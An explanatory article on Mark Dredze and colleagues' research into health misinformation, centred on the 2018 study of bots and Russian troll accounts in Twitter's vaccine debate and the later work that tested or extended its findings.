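# Mark Dredze on health misinformation, vaccine debates and Russian troll accounts

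## Dredze's early vaccine research and the design of the 2018 Twitter study

Mark Dredze is a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore who applies natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, to public health and medicine. Much of his work looks for evidence about illness, behaviour and belief in text written for other purposes, such as tweets or medical records. In 2018 he and seven co-authors reported in the *American Journal of Public Health* that automated accounts and Russian trolls had amplified the vaccine debate on Twitter, now X.

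Dredze received his doctorate from the University of Pennsylvania in 2009 and joined the Johns Hopkins faculty the same year. He had earlier earned degrees in computer science and computer engineering from Northwestern and a master's in modern Jewish history from Yeshiva University. An older biography, George Washington University's *Mark Dredze*, lists tobacco control, vaccination, infectious disease surveillance, mental health, drug use and gun violence prevention among his public health subjects. He is now the John C. Malone Professor of Computer Science at Johns Hopkins. In an announcement dated 13 October 2025, the university named him the first director of its Data Science and AI Institute. The appointment took effect on 1 November, according to Baltimore Fishbowl's *Computer scientist Mark Dredze named inaugural director*.

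### Reading public health from Twitter

In 2011 Dredze led a team that released one of the first broad studies of Twitter as a source of public health information, including forecasts of seasonal flu, according to Baltimore Fishbowl. People mention on Twitter that they are ill, and a classifier (a program that learns from labelled examples to sort text into categories) can separate those who have the flu from those who are only talking about it. Members of the group later built a similar classifier to track flu vaccination over time and by region.

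Opinions about vaccines are harder to track than symptoms, but there was some reason to think tweets could reveal them. In 2011 Marcel Salathé and Shashank Khandelwal had found that vaccine sentiment on Twitter correlated with vaccination rates across the United States. In 2016 Dredze, David Broniatowski and two colleagues argued for this kind of research in a short article, *Understanding Vaccine Refusal: Why We Need Social Media Now*. Surveys of parents take months and limit them to prewritten answers, whereas tweets arrive every day in people's own words.

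A second 2016 paper, by Broniatowski, Karen Hilyard and Dredze, examined communication during the measles outbreak that began at Disneyland in California. It looked at the "gist" of news articles, the bottom-line message that a reader takes away. Many arguments against vaccines claim to present both sides but still leave the reader with a clear gist. According to *Weaponized Health Communication* (Broniatowski, Jamison and colleagues, 2018), this combination helped news articles spread through social media during the outbreak. The finding does not cover who shared the articles.

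Dredze's vaccine research began to address politics the following year. In *Vaccine opponents' use of Twitter during the 2016 US presidential election*, Dredze, Wood-Doughty and colleagues (2017) looked at vaccine opponents as participants in a national campaign and drew implications for health policy. The paper appeared in August 2017, about three months before a list of Russian accounts became available outside Twitter and Congress.

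All of this research assumes that each account belongs to a person expressing their own views. If a large share of vaccine tweets came from software or from people playing a part, counting them would not accurately measure public opinion, so the 2018 study was in part a test of the group's own method. *Hidden Agendas for Online Vaccination*, Broniatowski's slides on the study, lists distorted measurement of public opinion as a problem for academics, alongside distorted perceptions among the public.

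Surveys showed broad agreement among Americans that vaccines work, yet earlier research had estimated that as many as 50% of tweets about vaccines expressed antivaccine beliefs. Part of that gap could be due to selection, since people who are content with vaccines have little reason to tweet about them, but manipulation was another possible explanation.

### The bot challenge and the Russian accounts

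In 2015 the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a Bot Challenge in which teams had to find "influence bots", automated accounts built to sway opinion, in a stream of tweets about vaccines. The teams found networks of bots that spread vaccine misinformation, but Broniatowski and colleagues complain that the public health community largely overlooked the implications. Health researchers had concentrated on antivaccine messages and how to answer them, and had paid much less attention to who was producing them. A contest to detect bots also doesn't show how much they change the overall conversation, or in which direction.

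The investigations into the 2016 election supplied a second body of evidence, which made the 2018 study possible. The Internet Research Agency (IRA) was a Russian company, backed by the government, that ran fake American accounts; a US grand jury indicted it in early 2018. In November 2017 the technology site Recode published a list of 2,752 accounts that Twitter had identified as Russian trolls. A few months later NBC News published more than 200,000 tweets from such accounts, which Twitter had deleted. According to MedCity News (2018), the study's troll accounts came from these two sources. The NBC release seems to have prompted the troll part of the work. CBS News reported that the researchers noticed vaccine tweets in the collection, some with the unfamiliar hashtag #VaccinateUS, and at first found them "kind of weird".

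Broniatowski, an engineer at George Washington University, led the team, which included SiHua Qi and Lulwah AlKulaib from the same university. It also included Amelia Jamison and Sandra Crouse Quinn, from public health at the University of Maryland. Tao Chen, Adrian Benton and Dredze, all from Johns Hopkins, supplied the language technology, and Dredze helped design the study.

### Bots, trolls and other accounts

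A bot is a social media account that posts automatically. Plenty of bots are harmless or useful, and Broniatowski gives the example of one that helped officials in Chicago to find dirty restaurants. A troll, in the sense that matters here, is a person who posts under a false identity in order to provoke discord. An IRA employee who writes as an American named "Jessica Bowers" is a troll, though no software need be involved. (In everyday English the word covers anyone who posts inflammatory messages, under whatever name.)

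A cyborg falls between the two: a person runs the account, but software takes over some of the time. A troll may set one up to save labour. An ordinary user's account also becomes a cyborg, without the user knowing, when a spammer steals the password. Content polluters are accounts that spread malware, unsolicited advertising or other disruptive material. A typical one posts a shortened link that hides its destination, and readers who click it land on a page that installs a virus.

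Amplification means repeating messages through many accounts so that a view or dispute looks more widespread than it is. A network of bots that retweet one another can make one operator's message look like the independent opinion of hundreds of people. An operator who promotes both sides of a settled question may create false equivalence, the mistaken impression that the two sides have equal support or evidence. Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent behind it, and disinformation is content that someone spreads to deceive. A parent who believes an invented story about a vaccine injury and passes it on is spreading misinformation, while the person who invented it was spreading disinformation.

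The definitions of a troll and of disinformation both include intent, which cannot be determined from a tweet. The study did not try to infer each account's motives. It counted an account as a Russian troll if the account was on a published list, so the accuracy of the label depends on the accuracy of the list. Broniatowski acknowledged to MedCity News that the analysis could not establish what the Russian accounts were trying to achieve.

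### The data and the three analyses

The study was retrospective and observational, and used 1,793,690 tweets from 14 July 2014 to 26 September 2017. Broniatowski told MedCity News that the team had not designed it to look at effects on vaccination, and added that exposure to the vaccine debate is known to make people delay vaccines and distrust their doctors. That second statement draws on earlier research, and the researchers could not test it with the tweets. They also did not measure how many users saw a given message.

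In the first analysis, the team tested whether bots and trolls tweet about vaccines more than the average user does. They took accounts from seven public lists. The Russian trolls came from NBC News and Recode. The other accounts came from academic research on bot detection and included content polluters, fake followers (accounts that exist to inflate someone's follower count), crude spambots and more sophisticated bots. The team then counted the tweets from these accounts that contained a word beginning with "vax" or "vacc", and did the same for a similar number of random tweets.

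For each kind of account this gives four numbers: listed tweets with and without a vaccine word, and random tweets with and without one. The team compared the proportions with a chi-squared test. If O is the count in one of the four cells and E is the count that equal rates in both groups would produce, the statistic is

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E,

and a value above about 3.84 would occur by chance less than one time in twenty. Because vaccine words are rare in ordinary tweets, the size of the sample matters a good deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 10,000 troll tweets mention vaccines against 5 of 10,000 random ones. The trolls' rate is double, but χ² is only about 1.7, well within the range of chance. With 100 and 50 mentions in samples of 100,000 the ratio is the same and χ² is about 16.7.

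A comparison of this kind can show that certain listed accounts mentioned vaccines unusually often. It can't show what views of vaccines they expressed, since "vaccines save lives" and "vaccines kill" count equally, and it misses tweets that mention only a "flu shot" or "immunization". The test also treats every tweet as a separate observation, although tweets from one account, or from one office in St Petersburg, are hardly independent. The lists were convenient but not representative, and the research behind the content polluter list dates from 2011, three years before the first tweet in the data.

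The second analysis examined stance and included accounts that were not on any list. A machine-learning classifier first removed irrelevant tweets, such as any about the British rock band The Vaccines, from the researchers' stream of vaccine messages. The researchers then drew a random sample of the remaining tweets (9,994, according to Broniatowski) and ran the accounts that posted them through Botometer, an Indiana University tool that scores how likely a Twitter account is to be automated.

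Botometer is a classifier built from about 15,000 bots and 16,000 human accounts. Researchers had identified the bots by setting up "honeypots", decoy accounts that the bots responded to. Botometer's makers extracted many features from each account's tweets and profile data, then trained a model to tell the two groups apart. The model scores a new account by how closely it resembles the bots in that collection. Broniatowski and colleagues treated accounts with scores below 20% as very likely human, those above 80% as very likely bots, and those in between as uncertain. Some authors had no score, for instance because their accounts no longer existed.

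Even without Botometer's errors, which later researchers examined, these cut-offs leave a very wide middle range of scores. Sophisticated bots that imitate people are likely to fall in that range, along with cyborgs, which behave like bots only some of the time, and some ordinary users with odd habits. Trolls who type every message by hand are not automated, so there is no particular reason why Botometer should detect them.

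The researchers coded each tweet from the listed bots and trolls and from the random sample as provaccine, antivaccine or neutral. The Communication Initiative's *Weaponized Health Communication*, a summary of the study, gives the number of tweets from known bots and trolls as 900. The researchers made one comparison of polarized tweets, those that took either side, and another of antivaccine tweets in particular. The two comparisons help distinguish different strategies, because an operator who wants a quarrel would produce many polarized tweets divided between the camps, while one who wants fewer vaccinations would produce mostly antivaccine tweets. The analysis can relate stance to type of account, but it can't identify who runs the accounts in the uncertain range. A high share of antivaccine tweets among them could come from hidden bots or from sincere opponents of vaccination who tweet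 a lot.

For the third analysis, the researchers read the #VaccinateUS tweets. The hashtag appeared 25 times in the NBC collection. When they searched Twitter for it on 20 February 2018, they found only five uses, which suggested that the company had suspended the accounts and purged their tweets. The archive of previously saved tweets still held 253 messages with the hashtag from more than 100 accounts. These accounts had common American names and locations in the United States.

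The team sorted these messages by stance and theme and compared them with the vaccine arguments that other users were making. They cited work on a form of thematic analysis in which coders begin with categories from earlier research and add new ones as the texts require. Close reading can reveal features that a keyword count would miss, such as clumsy phrasing or an appeal to American politics. However, the sample is small and unusual. Broniatowski and colleagues attribute the hashtag only to IRA-linked trolls, so their reading describes one experiment by one organisation. The hashtag appeared 25 times among more than 200,000 tweets, or roughly once in 8,000, so it was probably a very minor part of what the IRA was doing on Twitter.

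## What the 2018 study found and how later research tested it

### Results by type of account

Russian trolls, sophisticated bots and content polluters all tweeted about vaccines at higher rates than average users did. Broniatowski and colleagues report chi-squared values of 102.0 for the trolls, 28.6 for the sophisticated bots and 7.0 for the content polluters, all above 3.84, the usual threshold for ruling out equal rates. A value of 7.0 or more would occur by chance about eight times in a thousand, so the "P < .001" beside it in the abstract looks like a mistake. Because the statistic also depends on sample size, it can't be used to rank the groups by how often they tweeted about vaccines.

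The trolls posted on both sides of the vaccine debate. Of the 253 messages with the hashtag #VaccinateUS, 43% were for vaccines, 38% against and 19% neutral, according to MDedge's *Russian Twitter bots and trolls amplify vaccine controversy*. Ordinary users also raised most of the same themes, such as herd immunity on one side and parental choice or autism on the other. Broniatowski lists a few of the trolls' themes that were uncommon on Twitter: God's will, comparisons with animals, and social class. One tweet complained that only the elite get "clean" vaccines.

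The researchers found the class theme strange and read it as an attempt to tie vaccines to American divisions. The surgeon David Gorski, who has argued against the antivaccine movement online since 2005, was less surprised. In *Are Russian bots being used to sow division over vaccines* (2018), a post on his blog Respectful Insolence, he pointed out that American campaigners had been bringing race and class into their messages for several years. For example, they had promoted a since-retracted claim that the measles vaccine raised the risk of autism in African American boys. A tweet about class is therefore weak evidence of a foreign author, although the researchers also had the link to the IRA accounts.

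Content polluters leaned antivaccine, posting antivaccine messages 75% more often than the average nonbot user. Broniatowski and colleagues offer two explanations. Vaccine opponents may have been sending messages through bot networks built for marketing, or the accounts' operators may have used alarming claims about vaccines to get people to click. Content polluters mentioned vaccine-preventable diseases less often than average users did, which gives some support to the second explanation, but the researchers did not test either one.

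Crude spambots, which are easily recognised as automated, were less likely than nonbots to post antivaccine messages. A study cited in the review *Characteristics of Antivaccine Messages on Social Media* (2021) found that 77% of the bots it examined were provaccine. It is therefore too broad to say that bots spread antivaccine messages.

### What "22 times" means

Many news stories led with a different number. RFE/RL's *Study Finds Russian Trolls Spread Discord In U.S. About Vaccine Safety*, for example, reported that troll accounts tweeted about vaccines 22 times more often than regular users. One of Broniatowski's slides uses the same figure as a heading and cites the paper. The abstract gives no such ratio, but the paper's chart compares each group's likelihood of tweeting about vaccines with that of average users. The 22 is thus a ratio between two rates and doesn't show how many tweets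 the trolls posted.

Some invented counts show the difference. Suppose 44 of 200,000 troll tweets mention vaccines, compared with 2 of 200,000 random tweets. The trolls' rate is 22 times as high, and χ² is about 38, a gap that chance is very unlikely to explain. Now suppose ordinary users post 500 million tweets over the same period, and one in 100,000 mentions vaccines, as in the random sample. They produce 5,000 vaccine tweets, and the trolls' 44 make up less than 1% of the total.

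The real counts were small too. Respectful Insolence puts the number of tweets from known bots and trolls at 899 over more than three years, and criticises news reports for leaving this out. Maryland Today says these included the 253 tweets with the hashtag, which leaves roughly 650 for all other tweets from the seven lists. Gorski accepted that Russian accounts had tried to stir up conflict over vaccines but saw no sign of a large effort. His reading of the numbers seems right to me, though the researchers worked from samples and published lists and so could not count every Russian account.

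### From balanced tweets to lost trust

When the paper came out, George Washington University's *Research Finds Bots and Russian Trolls Influenced Vaccine Discussion on Twitter* (2018) quoted Dredze as saying that the trolls seemed to be "using vaccination as a wedge issue, promoting discord in American society". He added that by playing both sides, they "erode public trust in vaccination" and expose everyone to infectious disease.

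The evidence is stronger for some steps of the argument than for others. The argument starts from the balance of the tweets, which suggests an aim other than reducing vaccinations. Sowing discord is a plausible aim, because the IRA used the same approach on other controversial topics, but research in 2020 proposed another.

The tweets also have to start quarrels, and those using #VaccinateUS didn't. Vanian (2018), in *Why a Russian Anti-Vaccine Trolling Operation Failed to Resonate on Twitter*, reported the view of Broniatowski, the study's lead author, that the hashtag showed "the anatomy of a failed information campaign". Virtually no real users replied to it. Broniatowski blamed the content, which included a warning that the Illuminati were behind vaccines, and said of the trolls that "sometimes they are just trying stuff". He gave this assessment in the week the study was published, and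 it fits poorly with the word "weaponized" in the study's title. However, it covers only the hashtag. Other troll tweets about vaccines may have done better, and people can read a tweet without answering it.

A third step doesn't require replies. Readers who see what looks like a lively dispute may conclude that the science is unsettled. Broniatowski told Branswell (2018), in *Russian bots tried to sow discord over vaccines during the 2016 election*, that tweets split evenly between the two sides still distort the picture, because the public is not evenly split. The arithmetic is correct, but the size of the distortion depends on the number of tweets added. If 100 of 1,000 tweets are antivaccine, adding ten evenly split tweets raises the antivaccine share from 10% to about 10.4%. Adding 1,000 instead would raise it to 30%.

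The last step in the argument, that an apparent dispute erodes trust and delays vaccination, rests on earlier research. Broniatowski told Gizmodo that the harm can occur even when the messages are provaccine. Broniatowski and colleagues cite, among other works, a 2013 study by Dixon and Clarke of news reports that gave false balance to the claim that vaccines cause autism. Reading a news report that sets out two sides is rather different from seeing a stray tweet, and the 2018 data don't show whether the effect carries over.

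The researchers therefore advised health communicators to avoid "feeding the trolls". Bots and trolls often retweet or alter what real people write, so a doctor who publicly argues with a vaccine opponent may supply material that makes both sides look legitimate. The researchers also suggested that if trolls aim for equal numbers on each side, less provaccine content could give them less reason to post antivaccine content. This is speculative, and a health agency that acted on it would give up messages that reach real people in the hope of influencing a few operators in St Petersburg. In the abstract, the researchers wrote without qualification that confronting sceptics "enables bots to legitimize the vaccine debate", but in the discussion they wrote only that it may. They called for more work on how to respond and recommended that practitioners continue to combat the false messages.

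### The 93% that nobody could classify

The study's claims about trolls concern accounts on published lists, but it also makes a much broader claim about other accounts. Accounts with intermediate or missing Botometer scores posted 93% of the tweets in the random sample of vaccine tweets. Their tweets were more polarized (χ² = 12.1) and more antivaccine (χ² = 35.9) than those of likely humans.

Broniatowski and colleagues describe these accounts in two incompatible ways. In the introduction, they write that 93% of vaccine tweets come from accounts that are verifiably neither bots nor humans "yet who exhibit malicious behaviors". In the discussion, they write that they "cannot claim that all, or even most" of the accounts with unknown scores are malicious, and expect only that malicious actors are more common among them. The data support only the second description, since an intermediate or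 missing score is not in itself evidence of malice.

There were some reasons to suspect the accounts in the middle range. They posted more tweets each, especially antivaccine ones, and users whose accounts had since disappeared were more likely to post antivaccine messages. Twitter had recently been removing bots and trolls, so some of the missing accounts were probably bots or trolls. But Respectful Insolence objects that some well-known antivaccine campaigners tweet so much that an algorithm might well give them an intermediate score.

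The size of the group is also a problem. If 93% of roughly 10,000 tweets came from unidentified accounts, only about 700 came from likely humans and likely bots combined. The researchers compared the stance of other groups with that of "nonbot" users, who came from this remainder. These users may not have been typical of people who tweet about vaccines, most of whom presumably fell in the middle range.

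Later work on Botometer gives more reason for caution. In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) collected daily Botometer scores for 4,134 accounts over three months in 2019. They deliberately chose accounts that were easy to classify, including members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and openly labelled bots. They also included accounts that Botometer's makers had labelled.

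One of their measures, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a randomly chosen bot scores higher than a randomly chosen human. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect tool would score 1. Botometer scored 0.85 on all the accounts combined, compared with the 0.94 its makers had published. It did well on American politicians and bots (0.93) and much worse on German politicians and German bots (0.76).

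A tool with a fairly good AUC can still produce many false positives, or humans counted as bots, because bots are the minority. If 150 of 1,000 accounts are bots, a tool that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the humans will label 205 accounts as bots, and 85 of those, or about 41%, will be people. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser also found that scores drift over time, so an account can cross a threshold without changing owners, and that strict thresholds did not remove the problem.

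Broniatowski's team was more careful than many users of the tool. The Pew Research Center had counted every account scoring above 0.43 as a bot, whereas the 2018 study left accounts between 20% and 80% undecided. This reduces mistakes among the accounts with the lowest and highest scores, but it leaves a very large middle group about which little can be concluded. In the paper's introduction, the team claimed more about this group than the scores could support.

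### Trolls with political personalities

The finding about Russian trolls didn't depend on Botometer, and other researchers could test it on a larger collection of tweets. In *Russian Twitter Accounts and the Partisan Polarization of Vaccine Discourse, 2015-2017* (2020), Walter, Ophir and Jamieson studied 2.82 million tweets from 2,689 IRA accounts. They sorted the accounts into nine invented American personas, ranging from Black Lives Matter activists to Donald Trump supporters, and looked at what each type posted about vaccines.

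The accounts' stance on vaccines tended to follow their personas' politics. Among accounts posing as Trump supporters, 54% of vaccine tweets were antivaccine. Vaccine tweets from accounts posing as his opponents were more often neutral (52%) than provaccine (38%).

This changes the meaning of "both sides". If ten fake conservatives posted only against vaccines and ten fake liberals posted only in favour, their combined output would be balanced, but someone who followed just one of the conservatives would see a consistent conservative character whose politics include distrust of vaccines. The likely harm is then more that people come to regard a view of vaccines as belonging to their party, and less that they think the science is evenly divided.

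Walter and colleagues also proposed that the IRA used vaccine tweets to make its personas more believable, which would help when the same accounts turned to the election. The 2018 paper had not stressed this motive. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, where some of the research took place, the messages served partly to "flesh out the personalities" of the supposedly American accounts. If so, a troll might tweet about vaccines without caring whether anyone argued back. This explanation also weakens the case for holding back provaccine content, since a fake Trump supporter who posts against vaccines to stay in character isn't trying to balance the two sides.

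The same May 2020 issue of the *American Journal of Public Health* carried an editorial by Broniatowski, Quinn, Dredze and Jamison, *Vaccine Communication as Weaponized Identity Politics*. According to both papers, such vaccine messages are about political identity at least as much as medicine. This view is close to Dredze's earlier remark about a wedge issue, and much further from the idea that trolls mainly create false equivalence.

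Only 1,968 of the 2.82 million tweets were polarized vaccine messages, about one in 1,400. In RealKM's *How Russian trolls polarized the vaccine debate*, the researchers are quoted acknowledging that the effort may be "small in magnitude", though they worried about its focus on Trump supporters and African Americans on Twitter. Vaccines were also just one of many health topics the trolls posted about. *Identifying and Analyzing Health-Related Themes in Disinformation* (2021) found posts on topics ranging from diet and weight loss to abortion and the opioid crisis, again from both left-wing and right-wing accounts.

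### Posting, exposure and effect

All of these studies counted what accounts posted. They did not measure exposure, meaning how often users could have seen the posts, and in 2018 there were only guesses about it. Broniatowski told Gizmodo that some of the accounts had hundreds of thousands of followers, and gave millions of impressions as a low estimate for the tweets combined. But a Twitter spokesman quoted in KQED's *America's Vaccine Wars Stoked By Russian Bots and Troll Armies* said that the company filtered automated content out of search and trends and that many users may never have seen it.

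Adam Dunn and colleagues measured exposure more directly in *Limited Role of Bots in Spreading Vaccine-Critical Information* (2020). They listed the accounts that each of 53,188 American users followed and matched them to about 21 million vaccine tweets from January 2017 to December 2019. Each tweet counted as a potential exposure for every user in the sample who followed the account that posted it.

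The median user could have seen 757 vaccine tweets in almost three years. The median for tweets critical of vaccines was 27, and for tweets from bots it was zero. Three quarters of the users had 12 or fewer potential exposures to bots. While 36.7% of users retweeted something about vaccines, only 4.5% retweeted a critical message and 2.1% retweeted a bot. Dunn concluded that bots play "little to no role" in shaping the discussion among American users, according to the University of Sydney (2020).

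The medians don't show the 5.8% of users, around 3,100 people, for whom critical tweets made up most of the vaccine content they could have seen. In this group, 35% retweeted critical messages and 8.8% retweeted bots, so even there bots played a minor part compared with other accounts. Dunn argued in an article for the University of Sydney that people should try to understand why misinformation matters to the communities where it concentrates, rather than whom to blame for producing it. Dunn also warned, in comments carried by Medical Xpress (2020), that counting malicious posts without checking what people see can make them seem more important than they are, which applies quite well to the coverage of the 2018 study.

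Dunn's results are compatible with the higher posting rates that Broniatowski's team found, because an account can tweet constantly and reach almost nobody. They do weaken the inference that such accounts shaped what most Americans saw. But the study concerned bots, and a Russian employee typing by hand would count as a human. Twitter had also removed many IRA accounts by the middle of the period. Potential exposure includes tweets that users scrolled past and leaves out those that reached them by other routes, such as search. The data also stop just before the pandemic. *One Year of COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation on Twitter* found that, during the pandemic, accounts sharing links to low-credibility sites had slightly higher bot scores than accounts tweeting about vaccines in general.

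It is even harder to establish whether the tweets had any effect. Julie Leask, a researcher on vaccine refusal who later worked with Dunn on the exposure study, doubted from the start that they would change parents' decisions. Parents who refuse vaccines don't usually do so lightly, Leask told Branswell, and "a few tweets from bots are unlikely to change this trajectory". Their beliefs, their experience and their community's idea of a good parent matter more. Amesh Adalja, an infectious diseases physician at Johns Hopkins, was more worried about undecided people, who might use an amplified "debate" as a pretext for skipping vaccines. Both may be right, since Leask was talking about people who refuse vaccines and Adalja about those who are still undecided.

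Researchers have since measured the effect of IRA accounts on political attitudes. Bail and colleagues (2020) followed 1,239 Republican and Democratic Twitter users over a month in late 2017 and found no evidence that interacting with the accounts substantially changed their attitudes or behaviour. Eady and colleagues (2023) found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposure during the 2016 campaign, and found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting. Both studies concerned politics rather than vaccination, so they bear only indirectly on Dredze's claim about lost trust. Studies of this size could also miss a small effect on a few hesitant parents.

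## From Facebook advertisements to COVID-19: ordinary users, credible sources and corrections

### Vaccine advertisements on Facebook

Facebook requires buyers of political advertisements to disclose who is paying, so the group could use advertisements to study influence without guessing who was behind an account. In 2018 the company opened a public archive of advertisements about politics and "issues of national importance", which it interpreted to include vaccines. For *Vaccine-related advertising in the Facebook Ad Archive*, Amelia Jamison, Dredze and their colleagues searched the archive for "vaccine" in December 2018 and February 2019. They exported 505 advertisements and kept 309 for analysis.

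The two sides had placed similar numbers of advertisements, 163 for vaccines and 145 against. The provaccine advertisements came from 83 buyers with little in common, such as a Walmart offering flu shots and the Gates Foundation campaigning against polio. Two organisations, the World Mercury Project and Stop Mandatory Vaccination, posted 54% of the antivaccine advertisements, according to Maryland Today's *Inoculating Against the Spread of Viral Misinformation*. Jamison said that a handful of well-connected people were behind most of these advertisements, rather than the grassroots movement of parents that people might imagine.

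Dredze said that "for a few thousand dollars" a small number of antivaccine groups can "micro-target their message". This is an important difference from the trolls, who had little control over who saw their tweets. The researchers counted advertisements and buyers, so the study doesn't show whether the advertisements changed anyone's mind.

Facebook's disclosure rule also worked against some provaccine buyers. A clinic advertising flu shots might lose its advertisement because it didn't think of itself as political and so didn't complete the disclosure, while antivaccine buyers were better organised and knew the procedure. Broniatowski argued that the political label suggested a debate where there was scientific consensus. In March 2019 Facebook promised to block advertisements with false claims about vaccines, but he noted that messages about "freedom" or "choice" got round the new rules.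 Fact-checkers can't mark such messages false because they express values.

### The most active vaccine accounts in early 2020

Accounts that already tweeted about vaccines were among the first to tweet regularly about the new coronavirus. In *Not just conspiracy theories*, Jamison, Broniatowski, Dredze and colleagues (2020) studied the 2,000 accounts that had used the word "vaccine" most often in 2019, in between 120 and 16,924 tweets each. Based on each account's profile and recent posts, two annotators classed 45% of the accounts as opposed to vaccination and 24% as in favour. The rest were no longer public or took no clear position.

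Of the 1,754 accounts with complete data, 17% scored above Pew's bot threshold on Botometer, and scores did not differ significantly between opponents and supporters of vaccination. Most accounts scored in the 2018 study's range for likely humans, which gives some reason to doubt the earlier suspicion that many vaccine accounts with unclear scores were disguised bots. However, the 2018 study sampled random tweets from earlier years, and Twitter had since removed many accounts.

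In February 2020 the researchers collected about 80,000 tweets on COVID-19 from these accounts. They sorted the tweets with a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that often occur together. The model produced 35 topics, and the annotators read representative tweets from each topic before assigning it to a category. Public health announcements and news counted as more reliable, general discussion as less reliable, and conspiracy theories, rumours and scam cures as unreliable.

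| Accounts | More reliable topics | Less reliable topics | Unreliable topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine opponents | 30.1% | 34.5% | 35.4% |
| Vaccine proponents | 45.3% | 43.4% | 11.3% |

These percentages describe topics, so they don't mean that 35.4% of the opponents' tweets were false. A tweet that debunks a rumour uses many of the same words as one that spreads it, so the model may put both in the same topic. The unreliable category also included rumours that nobody could verify at the time, such as claims of a Chinese cover-up, and an unverified claim may turn out to be true.

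The largest topic on both sides was how COVID-19 compared with other diseases, especially flu, and the comparisons often played down COVID-19. Some opponents of vaccination used them to dismiss "fear campaigns" by the media and drug companies. Supporters used them to promote flu shots, arguing that flu was the greater danger. Jamison and colleagues suspected that the supporters' message came mainly from vaccine activists with no medical affiliation, who spent much of their time arguing with opponents.

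Flu was killing far more Americans than COVID-19 in February 2020, so a tweet saying so could be accurate and still badly mislead readers about what was coming. Misleading people this way required no bots or trolls, and the researchers judged that limiting automated accounts was "unlikely to be helpful in this specific context".

### Source credibility as a measure of falsehood

Annotators can't read hundreds of millions of posts, so researchers often use source credibility, a rating of the website a post links to, as a proxy for whether the post is true. Broniatowski, Kerchner and colleagues (2022), again including Dredze, both used and tested this measure in *Twitter and Facebook posts about COVID-19 are less likely to spread misinformation*.

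In February 2020 the World Health Organization warned of an "infodemic", its word for an excess of information, some accurate and some not, during an outbreak. Many people took this to mean that falsehoods were widespread, but before this study nobody had checked whether posts about COVID-19 were less reliable than other health posts.

The researchers analysed about 325 million Twitter and Facebook posts, comparing those about COVID-19 from 8 March to 1 May 2020 with those on other health topics from the same weeks of 2019. They rated the linked websites using scores from NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, two services that assess news sites. They classed sites scoring at least two thirds of the maximum as "more credible", those in the bottom third as "not credible", and those in between as "less credible". Government and academic sites automatically counted as more credible. Just over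 half of the links led to sites with no rating.

Among rated links on Twitter, those in COVID-19 posts were 0.37 times as likely to lead to a "not credible" site as those in the earlier health posts, and 1.13 times as likely to lead to a "more credible" one. The differences on Facebook were in the same direction. Posts linking to the least credible sites were not the most widely shared on either platform.

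An earlier and larger version of the study, Broniatowski, Kerchner and colleagues' preprint (2020), *Twitter and Facebook posts about COVID-19 are less likely to spread false...*, covered about 600 million posts and counted the links in each category. On Twitter, links to "not credible" sites rose from about 186,000 in the 2019 health posts to about 427,000 in the COVID-19 posts, while their share of rated links fell from 8.7% to 3.2%. An infodemic in the World Health Organization's sense is a matter of volume, so the falling share doesn't refute the warning, but it does count against the popular idea that COVID-19 posts were unusually unreliable.

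The comparison also ends before COVID-19 vaccines existed. In George Washington University's *New Study Calls into Question Early Claims of COVID-19 'Infodemic'*, study co-author Sandra Crouse Quinn called for research on misinformation at later stages of the pandemic. *One Year of COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation on Twitter* found that reshares of unreliable vaccine news rose during 2021 while reshares of reliable news fell.

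To test the credibility measure, annotators read 3,000 COVID-19 posts: 600 from each of the three credibility categories, 600 linking to unrated sites and 600 linking to other posts on the same platform. In the preprint, 10% of the 3,000 posts contained a false claim, as did 24% of those linking to "not credible" sites. The published figures are somewhat lower. Misinformation appeared in 5.3% of posts linking to "more credible" sites, 8.5% of those linking to sites in the intermediate category and about 20% of those linking to "not credible" sites, which is 3.67 times the rate for "more credible" sites. The 10% is not an estimate of how much COVID-19 content was false, because the sample contained far more links to poor sites than a random one would.

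Of every 1,000 rated COVID-19 links on Twitter, about 780 led to more credible sites, 188 to less credible ones and 32 to sites rated not credible. At the published rates, about 42, 16 and 6 of these posts, respectively, would contain false claims. If a platform treated source credibility as a test of truth and removed all 32 posts linking to "not credible" sites, it would delete 26 posts with no false claim and miss 58 of the 64 with one.

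This calculation is rough, partly because the rates combine Twitter and Facebook. The annotators also counted a news report as misinformation if it repeated a false claim. Broniatowski and colleagues say the misinformation from more credible sites was of this kind, and that some of the reports were trying to debunk the claims. So many of the 42 posts were probably less harmful than the 6. Source credibility is still useful for comparing large sets of posts, as the researchers did, but it is a poor guide to any single post.

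Early studies in the spring of 2020 seemed to support hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, as a treatment for COVID-19, and major political figures called it a miracle cure. More rigorous trials later found no benefit. According to Broniatowski and colleagues' preprint, posts about the drug linked to "more credible" news sites more often than to any other category. Some of these sites were reporting on or checking the claim that the drug worked, and may have brought it to a larger audience.

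Whether a post about the drug counts as misinformation also depends on its date. In April 2020 it was fair to say that the drug might help, though not that it was a proven cure. By the end of the year, saying that it might help would have misrepresented the evidence. The researchers acknowledged that platforms would have struggled to defend labelling such claims as misinformation at the time. Rating the website doesn't solve this problem, because the rating doesn't change when the evidence does.

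Ratings failed in another way with the false theory that 5G wireless networks cause COVID-19. The largest group of links in posts about 5G led to unrated sites, including podcasts and other social media.

### Automated sharing of a mask trial

The group was still interested in bots. In 2021, *Spread of Misinformation About Face Masks and COVID-19 by Automated Software on Facebook* examined how people shared DANMASK-19, a Danish trial of masks. Ayers, Chu and colleagues, including Dredze and Broniatowski, wrote the study, a research letter in *JAMA Internal Medicine*.

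The researchers found 563 public Facebook groups in which someone had posted a link to the trial, and downloaded almost 300,000 posts from the five days after the trial was published in November 2020. They inferred automation from timing, classifying two groups as most affected if the same links appeared in both at least five times and at least half of them appeared less than ten seconds apart. In these groups the average gap between identical links was 4.28 seconds, compared with 4.35 hours in the least affected groups.

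Of the 262 available posts about the trial in the most affected groups, 50.8% made conspiratorial claims about it and 19.8% said that masks harm the wearer. In the least affected groups, the figures were 20.3% and 8.5% of 59 posts. The difference in conspiratorial claims is fairly clear, but the difference in claims of harm is much less certain because only five posts in the least affected groups made such claims, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 1.0 to 6.5.

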